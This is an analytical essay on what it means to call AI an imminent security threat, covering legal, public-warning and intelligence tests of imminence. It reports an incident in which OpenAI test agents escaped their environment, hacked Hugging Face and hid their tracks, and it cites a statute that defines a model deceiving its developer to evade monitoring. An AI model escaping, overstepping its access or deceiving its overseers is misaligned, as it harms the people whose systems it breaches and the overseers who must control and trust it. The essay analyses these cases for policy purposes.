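# Is AI an imminent security threat? What the claim means and how security analysts assess it

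## What is being claimed when AI is called an imminent security threat?

To call artificial intelligence (AI) an imminent security threat is to claim that AI systems are causing, or will soon cause or make possible, harm serious enough to affect a state's security, such as attacks on infrastructure, mass deaths, military defeat, or machines that people can no longer control. Intelligence agencies, legislators, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies all made versions of this claim in 2026. These versions use similarly urgent language but describe different events on different timetables, so a reader can accept one and reject another without contradiction.

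Four statements from that year sound alike. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of AI models able to launch major cyber attacks and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as Regan reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (2026). In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The same month the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told Congress it had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set safeguards. He also described a break-in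 that summer at the AI company Hugging Face as a "little Chernobyl". The break-in was carried out by OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Both of Hinton's remarks appear in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

The likeness disappears once one asks what would happen, by when, and who or what would do it.

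| Statement | What happens | By when | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | AI models become able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses | Within months | Attackers who use the models |
| Hubinger | Mass extinction | Within ten years, at odds above 10 percent | Left open in the newspaper's account |
| Hinton, on Congress | Lawmakers lose their chance to set safeguards | In about a year | Lawmakers, by not acting |
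| Hinton, on Hugging Face | AI agents break into a company's systems | It has happened | OpenAI's agents, during a test |

### Four senses of "imminent"

Hinton's Chernobyl remark is about harm that is already happening, whether AI causes it or someone uses AI to cause it. Incident reports settle claims of this kind, and there are such reports on the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) summarises investigations by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which reported that about 700 agents got out of a closed test environment, hacked into Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks.

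The Five Eyes warning means that AI systems able to cause serious harm exist or soon will, whether or not anyone uses them to cause it. The way to check this claim is to test the models.

Harm near is a stronger claim, that a serious harmful event is likely within a short, stated period. Hubinger's estimate has the right form, with an event, a period and a probability, but a decade is too long and 10 percent is too low to fit this definition. An example from 2024 covers a shorter period. Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs US officials, asked staff at leading AI laboratories for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during that year. The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, ABC 17 News reported, and Gladstone called them informal and probably biased. No such event occurred that year, but this tells us very little about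 whether the estimates were accurate, since even the highest implied an 80 percent chance that none would.

The last sense is that the time to act is short: the harm may be distant, but the last good chance to prevent it is close. Hinton's "maybe a year" belongs here. It is a claim about how long laws and safeguards take to put in place, compared with how fast the technology moves, and it gives no date for a catastrophe. (Lawyers and the authorities that issue public threat warnings have tests of imminence of their own, which match none of the four exactly.)

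### Threats, risks and threat models

In everyday speech, a threat is anything that can cause harm. Intelligence analysts reserve the word for an actor with the capability to do harm (skills, tools and materials), the intent to do it, and the opportunity (access to a vulnerable target). A gang with the skill and intent to shut down a power grid poses little threat if it cannot reach the grid. Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely event can still be a large risk if it would kill millions of people. A threat model is a description of who or what would cause a harm, by what steps, and against which target.

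Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. In the analysts' vocabulary, the threat is then the person, who already has the intent, and the AI system adds capability. In loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. The system then takes the place of the actor, and the term "intent" is hard to apply. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that nobody knows "what kind of goals or targets or intentions the model will eventually develop".

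Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some models, including some less capable ones, are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it.

Most of the alarm comes from four threat models. In the first, criminals or states use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software, allowing them to break into or disable systems that a country depends on. In the second, a person or group without the necessary expertise uses AI to make and release a biological or chemical weapon. In the third, one country's lead in AI gives it a military or economic advantage over its rivals, or the race for that lead pushes them into conflict. In the fourth, people lose control of AI systems.

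Speakers often combine these threat models. Leo McKee-Reid, who heads the AI safety startup Neolithic, named three in one sentence. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that the world is unprepared for AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, for bioterrorism and for "loss of control to powerful rogue AI". Each involves a different actor and different obstacles, so a finding about one is little evidence about the others. Some critics reject the whole list. In the same article, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence is coming and said the danger lies with the people who own the technology. Surveillance and the abuse of power at home are serious, but they fall outside these four models.

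### Why evidence for one sense does not establish another

The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence of harm under way. People also cite it as a sign that something far worse is near, but to support that claim they would have to show that agents behave the same way with safeguards on, that they would pick targets on which lives depend, and that defenders would fail to stop them in time. According to ABC News, the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all happened in tests for which the companies had deliberately removed safeguards. Jackson suggested that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. That is a reasonable worry, but nobody has observed such an attack.

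A model that could bring down a bank's defences will do so only if someone with access to it has the intent and opportunity to attack, and if the bank has not used similar tools to protect itself first. The Five Eyes agencies said that organisations that build AI into their security work can find weaknesses earlier and respond faster, as Regan noted. A year without such attacks does not show that the capability is missing, because those who have it may be waiting or may have no reason to attack.

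The last chance to prevent a harm can come long before the harm occurs. For example, a developer might publish a model's weights, and five years later someone might find out how to get help with a weapon from the model. The last chance to prevent publication would have come five years before the harm. Edouard Harris, one of Gladstone's founders, made this argument about open-weight models in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, saying that once a dangerous model is out, "all you can do is just take the damage". Conversely, an attack may be only days away and still be preventable if defenders can patch the software flaw in an afternoon.

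### How the claim developed, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early warning gives no date. On 30 May 2023, Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many others signed a one-sentence statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble mentioned "important and urgent risks", as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported, but the statement itself is about risk, specifically how bad the worst case would be, and makes none of the four claims.

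Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sorted the risks into three periods in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) to a Senate subcommittee. Short-term risks, already present or about to be, included bias, privacy and misinformation. Medium-term risks, two to three years off, were large-scale misuse of AI, above all in biology but also in chemistry, nuclear technology and cyber attack, as well as shifts in the balance of power between nations. Long-term risks came from systems autonomous enough to escape control.

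Amodei wanted senators to focus on the middle period, which he said had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). By "imminence" he meant that he expected a capability to arrive within two to three years. He extrapolated this forecast from three growth rates. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give combined growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year.

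Anthropic had also spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that are missing from textbooks and search engines. The models of 2023 supplied some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models two to three years later would supply them all unless someone put guardrails in place. This was a conditional forecast of capability, not a prediction of an attack. The period he gave ended in July 2026, so readers can now compare the forecast with that year's models.

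A drawback of sorting threats by date is that the threats assigned to each period change. The legal scholar Abiri (2025) used Amodei's three periods in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* but listed cyber attack as a near-term threat, while Amodei had placed it in the medium term two years earlier.

The Gladstone report of 2024, *Defense in Depth*, is probably the most misread document in this history. According to TIME, the State Department commissioned it in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract, and Gladstone, then a company of four, delivered 247 pages. No officials' names are on it, and Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote on the first page that their views did not reflect those of the department or the government. The report can therefore be called government-commissioned, but its conclusions should not be attributed to the US government.

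After thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, Harris and colleagues set out two categories of risk, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks with AI, as well as new uses in robotics. They defined loss of control more narrowly than usual, as a future system becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". News coverage focused on the phrase "extinction-level threat", which describes the worst case in the report. The executive summary gives no date for any catastrophe, and Harris and colleagues listed among the difficulties of the subject that "the timescale and degree of risk are highly uncertain".

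They did assert with confidence that the time to act was short. Policymakers had "a diminishing opportunity" to introduce safeguards, and AI was developing so fast that events might overtake an ordinary law before it took effect. Their remedies included a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. They described the trade-offs in terms of an "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system equal to the best existing one from scratch. Their example regime aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, to give planners time to respond regardless of when the harm might occur.

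By 2026 the Harris brothers expected an accident that would kill people. In an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Jeremie Harris described a scenario in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. He gave the timing only as "at some point", so the scenario is specific about the damage but doesn't claim that it is imminent.

Hinton made the remark on 16 September 2026, the day Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a closed briefing for members of Congress. NDTV Profit reports that he made it during the briefing. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, says he made it on his way out, and the South Korean broadcaster SBS also places it afterwards, so it was most likely a comment to journalists. His reasons were that researchers' forecasts for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, had shrunk from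 decades to a few years, and that AI now designs better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Neither reason implies a deadline of one year, and the press reports give no calculation for it. The deadline is also hard to test, because if Congress has done nothing by the autumn of 2027, no visible event will show whether the chance to act has gone.

News reports can easily turn a deadline for action into a prediction of when harm will occur. Hinton gave a year as the time left for legislation, but the title of SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), roughly "without safeguards, loss of control probably within a year", presents it as the time left before the harm. The same article reports two senators' different reactions to the briefing. Elizabeth Warren thought that only minutes remained to keep meaningful control of AI agents, which, like Hinton's claim, is about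 the time left to act. John Kennedy, the only Republican who attended, argued that even a 1 percent chance of AI endangering humanity would demand serious attention, an argument that would hold equally well if the danger were fifty years away.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, combined two senses of imminence in a post of 22 November 2026, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length. He wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", a claim that capability is near. He added that how humanity acts over the next year will matter greatly for the world that follows, which is a claim about time to act. Wang did not predict a particular harm, and he wrote the next day that the path "is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Will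 Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained to his followers that Wang had offered no alternative beyond proceeding thoughtfully.

Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician had found the proof with the company's Claude model and announced it two days earlier. Independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid, according to the Scientific American reporting cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Wang reasoned that AI research is far less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will soon automate that research and improve themselves. Even if the proof stands, it is evidence of capability in mathematics specifically. Wang conceded gaps in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and for a biological weapon those are much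 the same gaps that Amodei had described to the Senate in 2023.

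## What does "imminent" mean in law and in public threat warnings?

International lawyers use "imminent" to describe when a state may use force before it has been attacked. Public warning systems reserve the word, or a near equivalent, for their highest alert, and since 2025 three US states have included the word in AI laws. The tests for these uses differ in how soon the harm must be and how much must be known about it, and almost all of them assume there is an enemy.

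### The Caroline test

On the night of 29 December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States to destroy the steamboat Caroline. American sympathisers had been using it to carry volunteers and supplies to rebels on Navy Island, in the Niagara River. The militiamen drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American, Amos Durfee, died in the raid.

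Britain called the raid self-defence. The dispute flared again when New York arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, on charges of murder and arson. In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that the raiders had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive". Lawyers now call these two requirements necessity and proportionality. Britain accepted the test, and it became part of customary international law, the rules that come from what states do and accept as binding.

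The test is very hard to pass if read literally, since a cabinet that has time to meet has a moment for deliberation. The judges at Nuremberg used Webster's words in 1946 when they considered Germany's invasion of Norway. The defence argued that Germany had acted to forestall an Allied landing. The Allies did have plans to mine Norwegian waters and occupy Norwegian ports, but the judges found that no landing had been imminent and rejected the argument.

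Some lawyers allow even less than Webster did. They read Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", as ruling out any first strike. But most scholars think the older right to meet an imminent attack survived the Charter.

### Pre-emptive and preventive war

A state that strikes first because it is about to be attacked is fighting a pre-emptive war. In a preventive war, the attack is further off or there is no known plan for one, but the state strikes because it expects to be worse off if it waits. The US Department of Defense defines preventive war as war started in the belief that conflict, "while not imminent, is inevitable, and that to delay would involve greater risk". Most contemporary scholars equate preventive war with aggression.

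Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, though some historians dispute the label. Its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon. The Bush administration defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq as pre-emptive, but its argument was about weapons that Saddam Hussein might one day use or give to terrorists. An official commission later found that Iraq had no nuclear or biological weapons capability. Preventive arguments are especially prone to this kind of mistake because they rest on estimates of an adversary's future capabilities and intentions, which can't be checked against visible preparations for an attack, such as troops massing at a border.

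The claim that time to act on AI is short has the same structure as an argument for preventive war, since both rest on the danger of waiting. The objections to preventive war would apply to a government that proposed to sabotage a rival's AI project because of what the project might produce in a few years, but not to most people who make the claim, who are asking for laws and safeguards.

### Looser tests

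Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, thought Webster's standard too narrow. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he drew the moral line at "sufficient threat" instead of imminent attack and gave three conditions. The adversary must have shown an intent to injure, its active preparations must make that intent a real danger, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly increase the risk.

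Walzer's main example was Israel's first strike against Egypt in 1967. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Walzer doubted that Egypt meant to start the war, but he judged the strike legitimate, partly because Israel relied on reservists whom it could not keep mobilised indefinitely. So a threat can meet his test even if the enemy has not set a date for an attack or decided to attack at all.

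Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, wrote for a different enemy. In 2012 he published a set of principles in the *American Journal of International Law* on self-defence against armed groups that are not states. Whether an attack is imminent depends, on his account, on all the relevant circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
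- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- its likely scale and the damage it would do
- whether the state is likely to have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders

A state need not know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take if it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for expecting one. The British government adopted these factors in 2017. Some international lawyers objected that the principles reflected the views of powerful states more than the practice of states in general.

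Timing is only part of the first factor, and Bethlehem gave the factors no weights, so two lawyers can apply the list to the same facts and disagree. Lawyers can also read the factors broadly. An article in *JUSTICE*, a magazine published by an association of Jewish lawyers, cites Bethlehem in arguing that a nuclear attack by Iran on Israel was imminent even though Iran had yet to produce a bomb. The article treats a future capability as a present threat by assuming that Iran would fire a warhead as soon as it had one. Arguing that an AI model's future capability makes an attack imminent requires a similar assumption about intent.

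Bethlehem's last factor is central to what lawyers call the "last window of opportunity" reading. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), in which a group of international lawyers set out how the law of war applies to cyber operations, gives a version of this reading. Most of the group held that a state may act first when the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will lose its chance to defend itself effectively unless it acts now. The attack itself need not be close in time, but both conditions must be met.

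### The white paper on targeted killing

The best-known official use of this reading is in the Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), a white paper that NBC News obtained and published in February 2013. It considers when the government may kill an American citizen who is a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an allied force and who is outside the United States and away from active battlefields. It concludes that the killing would be lawful if an "informed, high-level official" had determined that the person posed an imminent threat of violent attack, if capture was infeasible, and if the operation complied with the law of war.

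They then explained that the first condition did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. They wrote that the threat from al-Qaeda "demands a broader concept of imminence", one that considers the window of opportunity, the chance of reducing civilian casualties and the likelihood of preventing future disastrous attacks. An official could find that an operational leader posed an imminent threat if he was personally and continually involved in planning attacks. A member's continuing role in al-Qaeda's campaign would support the same conclusion if he had recently taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat and nothing suggested that he had renounced them. In practice this shifts the burden of proof, because the finding can stand until there is evidence that he has stopped. The lawyers also concluded that no court was an appropriate forum for reviewing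 these questions.

Civil liberties groups and journalists objected that this definition made the word meaningless. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made that point to NBC, as Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) reported. Mother Jones' *Obama Targeted Killing Document* (2013) called the definition a "bald defiance of what words actually mean", since it required only a secret decision by the executive. Dixon Osburn of Human Rights First accused the government of redefining both imminence and the infeasibility of capture. The ACLU also worried that every later president would inherit the power, along with every "informed high-level official" in every future conflict. Congress's response was muted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Memo gives U.S. broad powers to kill Al Qaeda targets* (2013).

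Common Dreams' *Innocent Until Proven Guilty Imminent Until Proven Too Late* (2013) found the same reading in a 2011 speech by John Brennan, then the White House counterterrorism adviser, and a later speech by Attorney General Eric Holder. The article argued that imminence now depended on what a person might do in future, so he need not have committed any crime. That overstates the scope of the white paper, which covers only people already planning attacks.

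The white paper itself contains the government's reply. The lawyers used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as their example, arguing that a government that had to wait until the preparations were complete would not have had time to defend itself. They added that al-Qaeda operatives might disappear as the date of an attack approached, and that the government might not know of every plot, so it could never be confident that none was about to happen. They also argued that a strike at a time the government chose might kill fewer civilians than one made in haste.

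These are good reasons for allowing a government to act early, but weaker reasons for using the word "imminent", since the department could have called the threats "continuing" and defended a power to strike at them. Still, the critics overstate their case when they call the test meaningless. An official who applies it honestly must identify a person, establish his role and show that he keeps planning attacks. The test no longer requires a date for the attack, so someone who hears that a threat is imminent in this sense learns only who is dangerous and that the chance to stop him may pass.

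### Public warning scales

Officials who warn the public use "imminent" in a sense closer to its ordinary meaning. The US Department of Homeland Security's National Terrorism Advisory System has two levels of alert above its general bulletins. An elevated alert warns of a credible terrorist threat, and an imminent alert warns of one that is "credible, specific, and impending". Good evidence that terrorists intend to attack at some point would therefore not justify an imminent alert. Each alert expires after a stated period unless the department extends it.

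The United Kingdom has five threat levels: low, moderate, substantial, severe and critical. The top two differ only in timing, since severe means an attack is "highly likely" and critical means it is "highly likely in the near future". Critical used to mean that an attack was "expected imminently". To set the level, officials consider the available intelligence, the terrorists' capability and intentions, and the timescale. If they have no specific intelligence, they judge how close an attack might be to completion. Unlike American officials, they can therefore choose the highest level without knowing of a particular plot.

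Officials' use of the scale suggests what "near" means. The day after the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, they raised the level to critical because they feared the bomber had accomplices who might strike again. They lowered it four days later. The "months" in the Five Eyes warning about AI and cyber attack are long by comparison.

### "Imminent risk" in AI law

California was the first of the three states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). A developer must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If it discovers that an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell an appropriate authority,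 such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 contains a long list of definitions, and "imminent" is not among them. The developer makes the first judgement, with no guidance in the text on whether the injury must be hours or weeks away. The legislature also chose "risk" where most of the older tests have "threat". (CalMatters paraphrased the clause with "imminent threat", which blurs the difference.) A risk needs no enemy, and two of the four kinds of critical safety incident are things that a model does:

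- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

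In the first three, the harm has already happened. The 24-hour clause would then apply if more harm were coming, for instance if a model that had injured people were still running. Only the fourth covers a warning sign before anyone is hurt, and it leaves out deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so a near miss can fall outside the law. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is publicly known, so unless the damage were enormous, only the fourth kind could cover it. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' attempts to hide what they had done amounted to deceiving OpenAI, and about what the test was designed to elicit.

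New York's RAISE Act has a provision worded almost identically to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, signed an amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers ordinarily have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have reason to believe it has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline is 24 hours, as in California. A finding of imminence therefore shortens the deadline by two days in New York and two weeks in California.

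Illinois has followed New York's timetable. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's Senate Bill 315 requires developers to report to the state emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, and to separately notify the police or a public safety authority within 24 hours if the risk is imminent. The sponsor's announcement, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, can be read to mean that both reports go to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

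### Where AI fits badly

| Test | Who must threaten | How soon | How specific | What the finding permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline | A state or an armed group | At once | An attack that only immediate force can stop | Proportionate force in another country |
| Walzer | An adversary that has shown intent and is preparing | No date, but waiting must greatly raise the risk | Known intent and preparations | A first strike, as a matter of morality |
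| Bethlehem | An armed group | Immediacy is one factor among several | Place and form of attack may be unknown | Force in self-defence against the group |
| Department of Justice white paper | An identified senior al-Qaeda leader or ally | No date, but the chance to stop him may pass | Continual planning, with no particular attack | Killing that person if capture is infeasible |
| US imminent alert | Terrorists | "Impending" | Credible and specific | A public warning |
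| UK critical level | Terrorists | "Near future", in 2017 a matter of days | No particular plot needed | A public warning and extra security |
| State AI laws | Nobody: an incident is enough | Not defined | An incident that the developer has discovered | A duty to report within 24 hours |

As one would expect, the most serious powers mostly come with the strictest tests. The white paper is the exception, since it permits a killing on one of the loosest standards of timing. The AI laws are also vague about timing, but an unnecessary report to the police does little harm.

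Every row of the table except the last requires an attacker. A cyber attack by a hostile state can meet that requirement, because officials may know which unit is responsible, what it has done before and which networks it has got into. Without a specific attacker and plot behind it, the Five Eyes warning would not meet the American standard for an imminent alert.

Biological misuse is harder to fit into Bethlehem's factors. They allow for an unknown target and method, but they are still written for an armed group whose past conduct makes an attack probable. A novice who gets the missing steps from a model may have no record of violence and belong to no group. Until the authorities find this person, they can estimate only how many such people there might be and how much a model would help them.

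In a loss-of-control case, there may be no adversary until the event. Walzer's first condition, a shown intent to injure, does not apply to a model that is still doing what its developer wants. The developer has no hostile intent either, and if it is a domestic company, the government can regulate it without invoking self-defence. Before the Hugging Face break-in, nobody could have named the agents as a threat the way an official names a terrorist, because they were OpenAI's tools in its own test.

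One could leave out the attacker and ask only how likely the harm is, how soon it would come and how bad it would be, as flood forecasters already do. The state AI laws move slightly in this direction, but they apply only after an incident has occurred, and most warnings about AI concern incidents that have not happened yet.

Hinton's "maybe a year" partly resembles the last-window reading. He described a closing opportunity to act, but he identified no attacker clearly committed to exploiting what would follow. That omission would defeat a request for permission to bomb a data centre, but Hinton was asking Congress for safeguards, which legislatures can pass without a finding of imminence. They regulate nuclear reactors and aircraft without showing that a particular accident is about to happen.

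## How do analysts tell a near threat from a speculative one?

Intelligence analysts assess whether a threat exists and how close it is. This comes before a legal finding of imminence, which determines what someone may do about the threat. Analysts ask who could cause the harm and who wants to, look for signs of preparation, and judge how good their evidence is before they state a probability. Most of their methods come from watching armies and terrorist groups, and several work less well on AI.

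### Capability, intent and opportunity

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote that the threat one state perceives in another is its estimate of the other's capability multiplied by its estimate of the other's intent. If either estimate is zero, so is the perceived threat. Britain sees no French intent to attack it, so it does not fear French nuclear weapons. Similarly, an extremist who wants to sink a navy but is known to lack the means is not seen as a threat to it. Bad estimates can lead a state to perceive a large threat where none exists.

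Analysts now consider opportunity as well as intent and capability. British officials do something similar for the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, they assess terrorist and cyber attacks by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, then combine the three into a single percentage.

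An older, stricter British rule allowed a deliberate threat into the national risk assessment only if credible intelligence showed that potential perpetrators had both the intent and the capability, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). A hazard, such as a flood or an accident, needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. Including loss of control over an AI system would have been hard to justify under either test, because it has no perpetrator in the usual sense and nobody has the accident statistics needed to estimate its likelihood.

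Under an old military rule, intelligence officers estimate an enemy's capabilities but not his intentions. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Cynthia Grabo (2002) thought this was right for a field commander but inadequate for a government, which needs to know what the enemy is going to do. Grabo specialised in strategic warning in Washington from 1949 to 1980, and the book condenses a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s.

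She pointed out that capability can be harder to measure than intent. American intelligence considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1950s. The Chinese forces that gathered in Manchuria before the offensive in Korea in November 1950 were probably at least twice as large as most estimates. Intent often shows in the capability itself, because states rarely pay for a great military build-up without expecting to use it. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could tell from the build-up across the Channel that an invasion was coming.

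A jump in AI capability is usually poor evidence that anyone means harm, because companies build frontier models to sell them, and the skill that lets a model repair software also lets it find flaws to exploit. Capability is somewhat stronger evidence of intent when someone builds a tool with few peaceful uses, such as one for disabling a particular make of power-station controller.

### The trouble with multiplying scores

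After the 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence to decide which sites to protect. Threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage. If the chance of an attempt is 10 percent, the chance of success is 50 percent, and a successful attack would kill 200 people, the risk is 10 expected deaths.

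The arithmetic is sound for a single site if the numbers are real probabilities. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox gave several reasons to distrust it in practice. The three terms depend on one another, because attackers look for weak targets. A fence around one power station lowers its vulnerability and may raise the threat to the next one. The numbers are also subjective, so two competent analysts can rank the same sites differently from the same evidence.

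Multiplying scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, instead of using probabilities, can rank threats in the wrong order. Suppose each point on either scale stands for a tenfold increase. A rare catastrophe that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact gets a total of 5. A more ordinary danger that scores 2 and 3 gets 6, so it ranks higher. But the catastrophe's expected harm is ten times greater, because its impact is a hundred times larger and its likelihood only ten times smaller. This method can underrate any threat that is unlikely and enormous, as the worst AI scenarios are. The Cabinet Office avoids the problem for likelihood and impact by plotting them on separate axes of a chart.

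### Indicators

An indicator, in Grabo's usage, is a step an adversary should or may take before it attacks, such as calling up reservists. An indication is information that the step is under way. Analysts draw up lists of indicators in advance from logic and long precedent, from the adversary's known doctrine, and from what it did in its last crisis. For AI agents that escape human direction, analysts have very few past cases to draw on, and the Hugging Face break-in is one of the few anyone has studied in detail.

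Even in a major crisis, only a small fraction of the steps on an indicator list will occur, and intelligence collectors will see only some of those. Grabo warned that merely ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". An indicator is useful to the extent that it appears more often before an attack than at other times.

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives, makes this exact. The analyst first fixes a period, say six months, and assigns a starting probability to each possibility. Grabo's example starts with a 20 percent chance of an attack in force, 30 percent of a limited attack and 50 percent of no attack. Suppose the adversary then calls up its reservists, which it would do 90 percent of the time before an attack in force, 60 percent before a limited one and 15 percent when no attack is planned (these three figures are invented). Multiplying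 each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.075, or about 41, 41 and 17 percent once they are scaled to add to one. This single report has raised the chance of some kind of attack from 50 to 83 percent.

An AI model's high score on a hacking test is weak evidence that an attack is coming, because scores would rise even if nobody were planning one. An offer to sell a water company's stolen passwords to a known criminal group would be stronger evidence.

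Grabo was unenthusiastic about the mathematics, because refining the figures does not improve poor information and calculation can make it look more accurate than it is. She thought the benefit came from having to put a number on each piece of evidence, which shows colleagues where they disagree and sometimes reveals that one of them has never seen a vital report.

AI companies also have indicators in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will handle dangerous models. Ideally, a company picks a measurable sign of risk, sets a threshold, and states in advance what protection must be in place once a model crosses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent,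 with a median of 18 percent.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already listed. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, so actual practice may be better or worse. Still, a company with a vague threshold can decide after the test whether the model has crossed it, which defeats the purpose of choosing an indicator beforehand.

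### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is a judgement that an attack is probable, and it can come weeks or months ahead. Grabo stresses in her book that it is "not a forecast of imminent attack". The date is the part of the forecast that analysts are most likely to get wrong. Tactical warning, strictly defined, comes when the attacking forces are already moving towards the target.

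Her cases support this. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch nearly every date in advance, and when he gave them the right one in May 1940, they did not even alert their forces. In October 1969, American analysts began forecasting a North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos, which did not come until mid-February. They had repeated the forecast for eight weeks and then dropped it because readers had started to ask where the offensive was.

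Analysts erred in another way before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. At the start of the month, they judged that Soviet forces were ready. Moscow and Prague then reached a shaky political agreement, and the analysts put less stress on the Soviet capability to invade, although the troops were still in place and preparations continued. The invasion began on the night of 20 August.

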